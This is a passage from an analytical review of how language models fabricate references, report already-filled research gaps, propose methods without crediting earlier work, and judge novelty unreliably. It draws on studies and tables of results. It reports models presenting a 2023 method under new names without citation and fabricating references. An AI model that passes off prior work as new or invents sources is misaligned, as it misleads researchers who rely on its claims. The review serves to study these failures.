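All these methods withhold some correct answers. The experiment by Kalai and colleagues allows a rough estimate of when that loss is worthwhile. When the scoring was not stated, the consistency check made GPT-5 lose seven correct answers per hundred questions and avoid thirty wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, the check therefore raises the score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.23 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, which lost ten correct answers and avoided nineteen wrong ones, the threshold is about 0.53. Nearly anyone who relies on references would set the penalty for a false one above both thresholds.

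The harm from a fabricated reference varies with its use, so a single fixed penalty can be unsuitable. *UtilityBench* (2026) addresses evaluation in such cases. A student who plans to look up every suggestion loses a minute on a fabricated reference, and may want to see leads even when the model is only 30% confident in them. An author who pastes the same reference into a conference submission risks rejection. If that is 99 times as bad as a correct reference is good, the model should be at least 99% sure the reference is correct before giving it. The model could also abstain on part of a reference, for example by giving a title it recalls well and leaving the authors blank.

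Most of the evidence comes from trivia, which is easy to grade:

| Technique | Tests on trivia and other general material | Tests on references or scientific claims |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | SimpleQA | Model-written references, as a warning sign |
| Confidence threshold | TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA | SciFact, PubMedQA |
| Calibration guarantee | Biographies, mathematics, NQ | Scientific text |
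| Training to decline | TriviaQA, NQ-Open, logic puzzles, mathematics | Medical questions |
| Output gate | 50 constructed questions, 100 from TruthfulQA | None |

None of these tests covers claims that a research gap exists, and the techniques would be harder to apply to such claims. Calibration needs examples with known answers, but nobody has a large collection of gaps that are known to be open. Agreement between samples would also be weak evidence of a gap, because if the search has missed the county ecologist's study of owls, the model can report the same false gap in all fifteen samples.

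## Why do models report research gaps that have already been filled?

Most people who ask a model for research gaps assume that there are gaps to find. The model then searches only a small part of the literature, where it can find a stated limitation but miss the later work that solved it. It can also miss relevant work because papers use different names for the same thing. If the search finds no relevant work, the model may report that none exists. Some systems check gaps before reporting them, but those checks also cover only a small part of the literature.

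### A quota of gaps

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave six models background papers in computer science and had them propose research questions. They told the models to "identify meaningful, unsolved research problems", to look for gaps that the papers leave open, and to produce "exactly 5 research questions". A model that finds only two good gaps has to come up with three more. In that case the request rests on a false premise, and models often answer such requests anyway.

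Each set of background papers contained papers that a newer paper cites and builds on. The researchers had reconstructed the question that the newer paper addressed, so every set had at least one gap that somebody had already worked on. A model that proposed the published question would have matched the benchmark perfectly but also reported a false gap. Models seldom did this, and the closest of a model's five questions scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 1 means the same topic but a different question.

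It is unknown whether other papers had already answered the questions that the models did propose. Model judges rated these questions as highly novel, but they were told to compare them only with the background papers and ignore the rest of the field.

### A small part of the literature

*ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) describes a system that uses fixed rules to look for gaps in AI research. It collects up to 40 papers on a topic. A language model reads the first 12,000 characters (about 2,000 words) of each of the top 30 and extracts facts that link each method to the tasks it addresses and the datasets it has results for.

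The system then looks for missing links. Suppose three methods address the same task, and the system has found results on a certain dataset for only two of them. It reports the third method's missing result as a gap. The gap is false if that result is on page nine of a paper that the model read only up to page four, or in a paper outside the 40.

Limited access can shrink a collection further. In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) selected 250 papers on each of five machine-learning topics for their gap-finding system. They got usable text from 84% of the papers overall, but from only 137 of the 250 on reasoning models. A search can also miss most of the relevant papers, as the tools' searches did in the Spanish plume test.

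### Limitations that outlive their solutions

A paper from 2015 that describes a question as open will still describe it that way in 2030, even if it has since been answered. If a model collects such statements without checking later research, it reports old gaps as current ones.

ShadowMiner's prompt includes the 20 limitations that authors mention most often, whether or not anyone has since resolved them. Choi included this list so that the prompt would also cover limitations that the gap rules leave out. But the ranking may favour false gaps, because many people have a reason to fix a limitation that many authors mention.

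In one run of SGHA, Gharat and Komiyama chose the papers to match the work of the statistician Michael I. Jordan. One of the resulting research problems opens with the claim that "current variational models" for predicting what proteins do ignore the hierarchy among the categories of protein function. The two supporting papers date from 2005 and 2011, so they can't establish what current models do. Two of the system's checks had produced warnings that methods using the hierarchy already exist, but the gap still passed, with a score of 0.664 against a threshold of 0.6.

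Published accuracy figures for gap finding usually don't measure whether a gap is still open. In GAPMAP, Salem and colleagues tested models on stated and implied gaps in several ways:

- *Stated gaps in biodiversity reports.* People had labelled 657 gap statements in 286 paragraphs. A model's answer counted as correct if its wording was close enough to a labelled statement. The best model, Llama-3.3-70B, had an F1 score of 0.83.
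- *Stated gaps in COVID-19 papers.* The models often found more gap statements than the people who had labelled the set. The researchers therefore checked the models' statements for cue phrases from a dictionary of expressions of ignorance. GPT-5 did best, with an accuracy of 64%.
- *Implied gaps in biomedical paragraphs.* The researchers hid the sentences about future work at the end of 212 paragraphs and had the models infer them. A second program judged whether an inferred gap matched the hidden one in meaning. GPT-5 succeeded on 84% of the paragraphs, but only after the researchers had shown it three worked examples. Without these, it gave vague restatements or unsupported speculation.

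These tests measure how well a model finds or reconstructs what authors wrote. If a paper from early 2020 said that nobody knew whether a COVID-19 vaccine would work, a model that extracted that sentence today would get full credit.

In a small pilot, Salem and colleagues did ask whether the reported gaps were still open. GPT-4o read about two dozen full papers and listed the gaps they implied, and 18 of the papers' corresponding authors assessed the results. While 83% agreed that the gaps were factually true, 56% fully agreed that they were still open, 26% partly agreed, and 18% did not agree. Eighteen authors are too few for a precise estimate, and an author may not know of a solution in another field. Still, of these studies, this pilot comes closest to measuring the rate of false gaps, and it suggests that a model can read a paper correctly and still report a gap that is no longer open.

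### The same work under other names

The student in the owl example might search for "barn owl" and "turbine noise". The county ecologist's before-and-after study is titled "Acoustic disturbance of raptors", which contains none of those words, so a search with those terms will miss it in any database.

Systems that compare extracted facts have the same problem with the names of methods and limitations. ShadowMiner tries to merge different names for the same thing in three steps. It picks out pairs of names with similar spelling, merges those that are nearly identical in spelling or very close in meaning, and has a language model decide the rest. If one paper reports a "lack of training data" and another claims to solve "insufficient training data", but the system fails to merge the two, it lists the first as an unresolved limitation. If it merges two different problems, it hides a gap that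 is still open.

The first step compares spelling, so it would never pair "noise" with "acoustic disturbance". The names that differ most in spelling, such as those from separate disciplines, are therefore the least likely to be merged.

### An empty cell in a table

In Han's table of research problems and methods, each empty cell is a candidate gap. The table covers only the 12 papers, out of 100 in the collection, that the system retrieved for three queries. These papers fill 10 of the 70 cells. An empty cell therefore doesn't show that the combination of problem and method is missing from the other 88 papers, let alone from the literature.

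Han examined 20 of the 60 empty cells by hand and judged 12 to be plausible gaps. Of the other eight, four had only indirect support in the retrieved papers, three were too broad to act on, and one was meaningless. Because the sample is small, the true share of plausible gaps could be from about 40% to 80%.

A plausible research gap may already have been filled. If one researcher thinks a combination is worth trying, others probably have too, so plausibility may even be weak evidence that somebody has already tried it.

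The system at least records which papers it compared, so a reader can see that an empty cell means only that none of those papers tried the combination. Much of that information is lost when a model turns the table into prose and writes that no study has tried the combination.

### What an empty search is worth

The obvious remedy is to search for each gap before reporting it. Suppose a model proposes 100 gaps, of which earlier work has filled 60, and a search finds existing work 80% of the time. The search exposes 48 of the 60 false gaps. It finds nothing for the other 12, or for the 40 gaps that really are open. That leaves 52 gaps, and 12 of them are false:

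0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 23%

The result depends heavily on search recall:

| Search recall | False gaps the search misses | Gaps left after the search | Chance that a remaining gap is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| 40% | 36 | 76 | 47% |
| 60% | 24 | 64 | 38% |
| 80% | 12 | 52 | 23% |
| 90% | 6 | 46 | 13% |
| 95% | 3 | 43 | 7% |

In the Spanish plume test, Codex's recall was close to the 40% row without a library login and the 80% row with one. A search would need a recall of about 96% to reduce the chance of a false gap to 5%.

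To catch a false gap, the search has to retrieve the paper that fills it, and the model has to recognise that the paper does so. If the search retrieves the paper 80% of the time and the model recognises it in three quarters of those cases, only 60% of false gaps are caught. If 60% of the proposed gaps had already been filled, 38% of the gaps left after this check would be false, compared with 23% if the model recognised every such paper the search retrieved.

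A second search helps a lot if it is independent of the first. If it also has an 80% chance of finding each paper the first one missed, the 23% falls to about 6%. But if the second search uses the same words in the same databases, it may find almost nothing new.

The result also depends on the starting figure of 60%, which is an assumption. If earlier work had filled only 30% of the proposed gaps, a gap that remained after a search with 80% recall would have an 8% chance of being false.

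Nobody has a good general estimate of that figure, but ShadowMiner provides a clue about how often researchers pursue the ideas that a model draws from the literature. Choi had ShadowMiner write 103 hypotheses from papers published before January 2026, then searched for matching papers from roughly the next nine months. OpenAI's o3 judged that 40 of the hypotheses had a match, meaning a paper that took the same core approach to the same problem. One of the matching papers actually predated the cutoff, but a duplicate database entry had given it a later date. GPT-5 rechecked the 40 matches and confirmed only 18.

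Between a sixth and two fifths of these hypotheses seem to have appeared in print within nine months. The true share could be higher, since o3 looked at no more than five papers per hypothesis. A model working from a collection nine months out of date would present all of those published hypotheses as untried.

### Systems that check their gaps

SGHA screens its gaps before it turns them into research problems. It runs on a single open model with nine billion parameters:

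1. The model extracts the methods, assumptions, limitations and results from each paper, and a program links them in a graph.
2. The program looks for fixed patterns in the graph, such as several methods that fail under the same condition. Each match is a candidate gap.
3. The model labels each candidate as trivial, known and open, known and solved, or novel. The program drops those labelled trivial or solved.
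4. Further prompts have the model look for supporting evidence, look for counterevidence, and judge whether the problem is feasible and makes sense. A final prompt asks for a cautious overall verdict. The program admits a gap if its score is at least 0.6 and the final verdict is not a rejection.
5. The model writes up the surviving gaps and suggests broader versions, and a separate prompt rejects versions that merely sound more ambitious.

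Across the five topics, 39 gaps passed the fourth step and led to 15 research problems.

The third step should catch false gaps, but it has three weaknesses. The prompt defines a solved gap as one "already substantially addressed in literature published after 2021", so a gap closed in 2019 doesn't strictly qualify. If the model returns fewer labels than there are candidates, the program keeps the unlabelled ones. And the only evidence is the selected papers and whatever a fairly small model learned in training.

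Gharat and Komiyama state that the screen does not prove novelty outside the collection. They had five language models rate the research problems for qualities such as clarity and grounding, but did not evaluate novelty in the wider literature. The results therefore do not show how many of the 39 gaps were false.

One strength of SGHA is that it doesn't have to report a set number of gaps. When it had only 50 papers on bandit problems, which concern repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs, one gap passed the checks but no research problem survived the last step. In such cases the system reports that the evidence is too weak, which is better than padding a list of gaps.

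ShadowMiner finds gaps in 40 papers on a topic, but other papers in the wider collection may already fill them, so Choi added a second search. For each hypothesis, the system searches the wider collection by keyword and by meaning, and retrieves the titles and abstracts of the three closest papers. Three language models then vote on whether these papers already cover the hypothesis.

They labelled 26 of the 103 hypotheses as existing, 74 as new and 3 as unclear. By this count, a quarter of the ideas that had passed the earlier stages were already in the literature. However, when Choi gave o3 the same hypotheses and abstracts, its labels matched 66 of the 74 "new" labels but only 2 of the 26 "existing" ones. The same search therefore exposes either 26 false gaps or 4, depending on which models judge the hypotheses.

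Without human labels, nobody can tell which count is more accurate. Part of the difficulty may be that ShadowMiner builds its hypotheses from the text of papers but compares them only with abstracts, which leave out most of what a paper did. It will therefore usually miss a paper that fills a gap with a minor experiment.

It isn't clear that the rules for finding gaps help either. On three topics, Choi compared hypotheses written with and without the list of gaps in the prompt. Of the hypotheses written with the list, 13 of 36 matched a later paper, compared with 13 of 32 written without it.

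### Open problems with published answers

People also believe in research gaps that have already been filled, and a model's search can expose these mistakes. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. In practice, "open" on the site has meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. A problem labelled open may therefore already have a published solution, since nobody knows how likely the search was to find it.

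Corrections were common before language models were involved. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and some of them had been solved years earlier.

In October 2025, mathematicians began using a model to find the corrections. Scientific American reports that Mehtaab Sawhney gave ChatGPT one of the problems, and it pointed to an existing reference. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from academia to work for OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

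OpenAI staff described such results less accurately as the news spread. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the sequence. On 12 October, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by realising that someone had solved it 20 years before. Sellke then wrote of ten problems that were "listed as open", which was also correct. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, changed this to "previously unsolved" in a post he later deleted.

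Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, objects that the model had merely taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. The criticism of Weil's post is fair, but the search was a real achievement, because at least one specialist had presumably looked for each of these solutions and failed to find it. Weil mistakenly assumed that a problem was unsolved because the list showed no solution, and a model makes a similar mistake when it reads an empty cell as a gap in the literature.

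Since that October, AI tools have helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, according to Scientific American. They mostly helped by searching the literature, although in many cases models also combined known theorems into new or improved solutions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom count 652 problems that the site still listed as open in August 2026. Some of those may have published solutions too, because a problem stays on the list if the model's search also misses its solution.

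Models probably do better at finding published solutions to known problems than at proposing gaps because they have something specific to look for. Sawhney had a precisely stated problem, and one published solution, which a mathematician could read and check, was enough to show that it wasn't open.

### What a gap statement should contain

Researchers can turn a model's gaps around in the same way. Instead of asking what nobody has studied, the student can take each proposed gap and ask the model to find a study that fills it. If the search finds nothing, the student still has only an absence claim, but can report it in a form that others can assess. A defensible gap statement would contain:

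- exactly what is missing, such as a particular comparison in a particular species;
- where the search took place, including the databases, the languages, and whether it covered full texts or only abstracts;
- when it took place;
- how it worked, with the actual search terms and any citations that the searcher followed from one paper to another;
- the nearest work it found, and how that work falls short of filling the gap;
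- where the gap came from, meaning either the authors who stated it and the year, or the findings that imply it.

The nearest work helps readers judge whether the search was in the right area. The searcher can also estimate recall by listing ten relevant papers from another source, such as a colleague's reference list, and counting how many the search finds. If it finds eight, the 80% row of the table gives a rough estimate of the remaining risk. This estimate will often be too optimistic, because papers a colleague already knows tend to be easier to find than the obscure one that fills the gap.

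In the owl example, the model wrote that no study had compared owl breeding before and after a wind farm opened. The student could instead write: "A search of two databases on 3 March 2026 for 'owl' together with 'turbine' or 'wind farm' found no before-and-after study of breeding. The most similar study was Okoro's 2016 count of roosting owls." There is still no real gap, because the county ecologist filled it in 2009, but a reader who knows birds of prey can see from the search terms that the student never searched for "raptor".

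## When a model proposes a method, is it new?

Calling a method new means claiming that no earlier work describes it, and experts often can't tell whether that is true. In 2024, experts rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told experts to check model-generated ideas for copying from similar documents. The experts found that about a quarter of the ideas borrowed heavily from earlier work without credit.

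### Blind ratings

To compare human and AI research ideas, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each, on topics such as translation and factual accuracy. On the same topics, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, with the titles and abstracts of ten papers at a time in its input. It then removed duplicates, which left only about 200 ideas per topic, and ranked the rest. A language model rewrote the human and AI ideas in one style so that reviewers couldn't tell them apart.

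The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty on a scale from 1 to 10, and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The difference held up in three statistical tests, but the human ideas were not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

The scores also depend on what the reviewers knew or could find in the half hour they typically spent on each review. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea wasn't novel. If a reviewer neither knew nor found the closest paper, an old idea could get a high score. The human ideas tended to build more visibly on existing research, which may have made it easier for reviewers to spot what was old.

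### Experts told to presume copying

Gupta and Pruthi used the same agent to write new proposals. Twelve experts each examined three of them, choosing from five on their own subject. The study also included 14 published examples, some from Si and colleagues and some from The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. The instructions told the experts to presume that the documents were copied and to look for the sources, which often took more than an hour per document. They used this scale:

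| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches that of one or two earlier papers, step for step |
| 4 | Much of the method combines parts of two or three earlier papers |
| 3 | The method clearly resembles earlier work but doesn't follow any small set of papers |
| 2 | The method slightly resembles earlier work |
| 1 | The method is completely new |

Eighteen of the 50 documents (36%) scored 4 or 5, and only two scored 1. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the source papers' authors, who verified a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%). None of the 12 credited its sources. With so few documents, the true rate of verified cases could be from about 14% to 37%.

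Automatic plagiarism detectors were little help. The copied documents had passed the agents' built-in checks. In a separate test on deliberately disguised papers, Turnitin, OpenScholar and language models with a search tool were all inadequate. The language models did much better when they were given the source paper, so the main obstacle was finding it. Software that looks for shared wording finds little when a document describes an old method in new words.

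### One method under two names

One of the published examples is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal by Si and colleagues' agent for estimating how far to trust a language model's answer. Gupta and Pruthi matched it to "Generating with Confidence", a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues. The main steps correspond closely:

| "Generating with Confidence" | "Semantic Resonance" |
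|---|---|
| Sample several answers to the same question | Generate five attempts at a solution, using different prompts |
| Score how similar each pair of answers is | Ask the model whether each pair is consistent and mutually supportive |
| Build a graph that links the answers, weighted by similarity | Build a "resonance graph" that links the attempts, weighted by support |
| Calculate uncertainty from the structure of the graph | Calculate a "resonance score" from the structure of the graph |

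The proposal then converts the score into a calibrated estimate of uncertainty, using questions with known answers, which is a standard step.

The method looks original largely because it uses new names. A search for "resonance graph" would probably not lead to Lin's paper. The proposal also has its own motivation, the idea that human experts judge their uncertainty by how well their reasoning "resonates" with their experience. It lists existing methods, such as measuring disagreement within an ensemble, but leaves out the one it most resembles. Reordering the steps can also make a method look new, but here the order is the same.

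The citation is missing partly because the template that Si and colleagues gave to both people and the agent had no section for references. Lin's method could still have appeared in the proposal's motivation or among the methods to compare against, but it didn't.

All three blind reviewers gave the proposal 6 for novelty, meaning "reasonably novel" and probably different enough for a new paper. Two noticed a resemblance to self-consistency, which compares a model's answers with one another. The third searched for earlier work with exactly the same idea and "couldn't find" any. This reviewer named the graph as the part they hadn't seen before, although a graph was central to the 2023 paper.

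Lin's method compares answers for similarity, while the proposal has a language model judge whether whole chains of reasoning support each other. It might have made a reasonable paper with a citation to Lin and a test of whether the change helps. The AI Scientist team has argued that many of the uncited overlaps are omissions that human authors also commonly make.

It is also unclear whether "plagiarism" is the right word. The experts could see that two methods were alike, but not whether the model had reproduced a paper from its training data or combined the same common ideas on its own. Either way, a researcher who wants to use the proposal needs to find Lin's paper and cite it. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) reports on a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that also holds scientists responsible for proper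 attribution when they use these tools.

### What the instruction may inflate

Several conference reviewers of Gupta and Pruthi's paper worried that experts who presume copying will find it too easily. Gupta and Pruthi replied that people also find more bugs in code when they assume there are some, and that others can then confirm each bug. I think the comparison is only partly right, because it is clear whether a program crashes, but almost any method resembles an earlier one if the description is general enough.

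When the source authors checked the experts' scores, they lowered them by one point in 33% of cases and by two or more in 22%, even though they might be expected to see copying of their own work too readily. That makes the verified figure of 24% more credible. It also suggests that a single expert's score isn't very reliable, and only one expert scored each of the 36 new proposals.

The most serious weakness is that the experts saw no human-written proposals. When a reviewer objected, Gupta and Pruthi had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search the peer reviews of 990 conference papers from 2016 and 2017 for complaints about copying. Between 0.8% and 6.3% of papers drew serious complaints, depending on the conference. But the experts had been told to presume copying and the conference reviewers had not, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of AI authorship. A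 proper control would mix human and AI proposals and give the experts the same instruction for both.

The sample also includes ten published examples that Gupta had examined while exploring the problem. Six of them initially scored 4 or 5. If all six kept those scores after the source authors' check, only six of the other 40 documents (15%) were verified cases.

It seems best to treat 24% as a rough estimate for agents from 2024, most of which ran the same program. Gupta and Pruthi call it a lower bound, and more experts per document would probably have found more sources, but the biases in the other direction could be just as large. The estimate is compatible with the blind ratings, since a set of ideas can have a higher average novelty score even if a quarter of them are old.

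### How supplied papers shape an idea

Agents usually read some papers before they propose anything, so the sources of an idea may be in the model's input. In October 2026, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, measured how much each paper matters. Their full study covers 45,000 ideas by ten open models on 15 machine-learning topics. The tracing works like this:

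1. A model receives the titles and abstracts of eight papers and writes an idea with four parts: a motivation, a core idea, an approach and a plan for testing it.
2. The researchers remove one paper from the input and keep the text of the idea fixed. At each token, they recalculate the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens.
3. They measure how far these probabilities have moved, and average the result over each part of the idea.
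4. They repeat this for all eight papers. The paper whose removal changes a part most is the *leading* paper for that part.

For paper *k* and one part of the idea, the score is

A(k) = average over tokens of JS(π, π₋ₖ)

where π stands for the next-token probabilities with all eight papers, π₋ₖ for the probabilities without paper *k*, and JS for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

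In 79.3% of the traced ideas, one or two papers led all four parts. If the leading papers were chosen at random, this would happen about 10% of the time. In one example, one paper accounted for 70% of the total score for the motivation, while another accounted for 70% for the core idea and 85% for the approach. An old method combined with a motivation from elsewhere could produce this pattern, but so could a respectable attempt to apply a known method to a new problem.

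Wang and colleagues point out that the scores don't establish where an idea came from. Some of the concentration comes from the order of the papers. Even after shuffling, the paper in first place received between 22% and 35% of the total score, depending on the model, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. The scoring also covers only papers in the input, so if a model repeated a method it learned in training, one of the eight supplied papers would still score highest.

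The results are more useful as a guide to generating ideas. When models wrote several ideas from the same eight papers, the ideas were 6% to 18% less diverse than ideas written without any papers. Across different sets of papers, four of the five ways of selecting them made the ideas 10% to 18% more diverse. Changing the papers is therefore a better way to get a wider choice of ideas than asking again with the same ones, though average novelty changed little.

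### Do more elaborate workflows help?

Perhaps a system that criticises and develops its ideas copies less. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, compared five workflows. Six experts rated the resulting proposals from 0 to 5, without knowing which workflow had produced them:

| Workflow | How it develops an idea | Novelty |
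|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Drafts, criticises and revises | 2.17 |
| Sakana AI v2 | Varies a population of ideas and selects among them | 3.50 |
| GPT Deep Research | Splits the problem into smaller questions | 3.83 |
| Google Co-Scientist | Has several agents debate the idea | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reads many abstracts and looks for what they omit | 4.17 |

Saraogi and colleagues conclude that such workflows can reduce plagiarism, but they didn't search for copied methods. They relied on another set of blind ratings, and blind reviewers had also found "Semantic Resonance" reasonably novel. The test covered only five proposals, apparently one per workflow, so a high score may reflect one good idea, and the ranking could easily change in a larger test. The breakdown by field also lists six ratings for each of 25 combinations of workflow and field, which would total 150, but the study had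 only 30 ratings.

### New results and disputed credit

Models can produce new results. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof by its models that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as Mariella Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis is, roughly, that every algorithm for a certain basic logic problem takes exponentially long in the worst case. The models are very unlikely to have copied a forgotten proof. Some Erdős problems listed as open did have forgotten solutions, but so many computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis that a published refutation would have been hard to miss. Models therefore copy some of the time, at a rate that probably varies with the model and the task. The rate among proposals for prompting experiments in 2024 is weak evidence about the rate among proofs in 2026.

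A new result can still rest on earlier work that it doesn't credit. OpenAI also produced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to prove the announced result, so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited". A proof checker can't detect this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the ideas. The committee plans to keep checking for fair attribution as well as correctness.

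Credit is even harder to settle when the earlier work is unpublished. Suppose a model proposes a way to record feeding visits at owls' nests near turbines, and a team elsewhere has already tested the same method but not yet written it up. The idea may have reached the model through something the team shared, or the model may have produced it independently. No literature search could reveal the overlap, because the team hasn't published a paper.

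## Can a language model judge whether an idea is new?

Language models can't reliably judge whether an idea is new. In the most thorough test so far, the strongest judge separated most of the clearly new ideas from the clearly unoriginal ones, but small changes to the prompt reversed many verdicts. Developers use novelty judges anyway, because an agent can write thousands of ideas while an expert may need an hour to check one.

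### Labels from peer reviews

To test whether a language model can judge novelty, researchers need ideas whose novelty someone has already assessed. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) took these ideas from ICLR 2026, a conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

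A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones, each written as an abstract without its results.

Judges mostly have to assess ideas written by models, so the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 154 ideas, giving it only a research area for each. They assumed that each idea was less novel than the human idea it was paired with. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing who had written what. The professor chose the human idea in all 30, including the 25 that Opus 4.6 had got wrong.

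Six models served as judges: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one format, the judge received a single idea and decided whether it was novel enough for a leading conference. It answered three times, and the majority answer counted. In the other format, it received two ideas and chose the more novel one. It answered three times with the ideas in each order, to offset any bias towards the first idea, and an even split counted as a tie.

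| Test | Best judge | Worst judge |
|---|---|---|
| Single ideas, all human | Opus 4.6, 80.5 | Sonnet 4.5, 60.7 |
| Single ideas, human and generated | Opus 4.6, 88.9 | GPT-5.2, 64.5 |
| Pairs, both human | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, 83.8 | Sonnet 4.5, 74.0 |
| Pairs, human against generated | Opus 4.6, 86.4 | Sonnet 4.5, 39.6 |

The scores for single ideas are F1 scores averaged over the two labels, and guessing would give about 50. The scores for pairs are percentages of correct choices, with ties counted as failures. Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly on 39.6% of the pairs, tied on 35% and chose wrongly on 25%, so ties lowered its score more than wrong choices did. It had also written the generated ideas and may have favoured its own style.

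All the human ideas came from the extremes of the conference's ratings, where they should be easiest to tell apart. Most ideas fall in between, so judges would probably do worse on them.

### One sentence about reviewers

The scores in the table come from a long prompt that defines novelty and warns against crediting trivial combinations of known methods. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried three short prompts. GPT-5.4 gave these results on the 154 pairs of human and generated ideas (the counts follow from the published percentages):

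| What the prompt asked | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which idea is more novel, by the stated criteria? | 120 | 8 | 26 |
| Reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not. Which is the novel one? | 144 | 4 | 6 |
| Which idea is novel? | 63 | 15 | 76 |
| Reviewers judged one idea more novel than the other. Which one? | 92 | 9 | 53 |

The share of correct choices fell from 93.5% to 40.9% without the sentence about reviewers. GPT-5.4's verdict changed on 86 of the 154 pairs. At most 19 of those changes involved a tie, so the model switched from one idea to the other on at least 67 pairs.

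It isn't clear why the sentence matters so much. Only the human ideas had had reviewers, so a judge whose prompt mentions reviewers might look for the abstract that resembles a real submission. The effect remained when the researchers rewrote all the ideas in one format, though the content could still reveal the source. But the last prompt in the table also mentions reviewers and did much worse, so this can't be the whole explanation.

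All six judges did better on these pairs when the sentence was added, and Opus 4.6 got every pair right. This isn't a usable remedy, because the sentence says that exactly one of the ideas is novel. That was true in the test, but nobody knows whether it is true of two ideas that no one has assessed.

Other changes raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. When the researchers removed the warnings about trivial combinations, GPT-5.4's score on single human ideas rose by 10 points and Opus 4.6's fell by 7. A judge that is stable on human ideas may also be unstable on generated ones. Dropping the sentence about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 7 points when both ideas were human, but by 53 when one was human and the other generated. Opus 4.6's score fell by 21 points in the first case and 27 in the second.

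This matters most when developers use a judge to show that their system produces better ideas than a rival. Sternlicht and colleagues paired ideas by Opus 4.5 with ideas by Sonnet 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, Opus 4.5 won 38% of the pairs with the long prompt and 67% with the sentence about reviewers. With the GPT judges, its win rate moved by at most about 7 points.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal. The judges first rated originality from memory, and on average scored ideas from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 higher than ideas from The AI Scientist running on the same model (6.4 against 4.7). They then rated how much of each method already appeared in ten retrieved papers, and by that measure The AI Scientist's ideas were more novel (5.8 against 5.4). A developer could report either score as "novelty", although the two measure different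 things.

### Why related papers helped so little

A judge working from memory may not know the closest earlier paper. Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five abstracts of related work for each idea. On pairs of human and generated ideas, Opus 4.5 improved by about 16 points and Sonnet 4.5 by about 12, but the other four judges did not improve.

GPT-5.4's written reasoning suggests why. When it judged single ideas, the abstracts changed 22 of its verdicts from right to wrong. They must have corrected about as many, since its overall score rose slightly. The researchers examined ten of the 22 and found errors in both directions.

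One human idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, tree-sliced Wasserstein and Sobolev metrics. Its reviewers had praised the combination. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 noted that both metrics were known but judged the combination to be new. When given papers on each metric separately, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients" and rejected it.

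The opposite happened with a generated idea called ChemoSense, a system for learning about taste and smell from images, text, audio and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 first rejected it as "a broad composition of known components". The search then returned five papers on subjects such as predicting smells and retrieving recipes. None covered all of ChemoSense, so GPT-5.4 accepted it as novel. This is the same mistake as reading an empty cell in a table of twelve papers as a research gap. The prompt made this mistake more likely because it defined novelty relative to the supplied papers.

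In both cases the judge had information about the component ideas and had to assess how much their combination added, which more papers don't settle. The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, with unlimited web searches and a very high reasoning setting. It scored 78 on single ideas, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Two purpose-built novelty checkers from research systems also did worse than a plain prompt.

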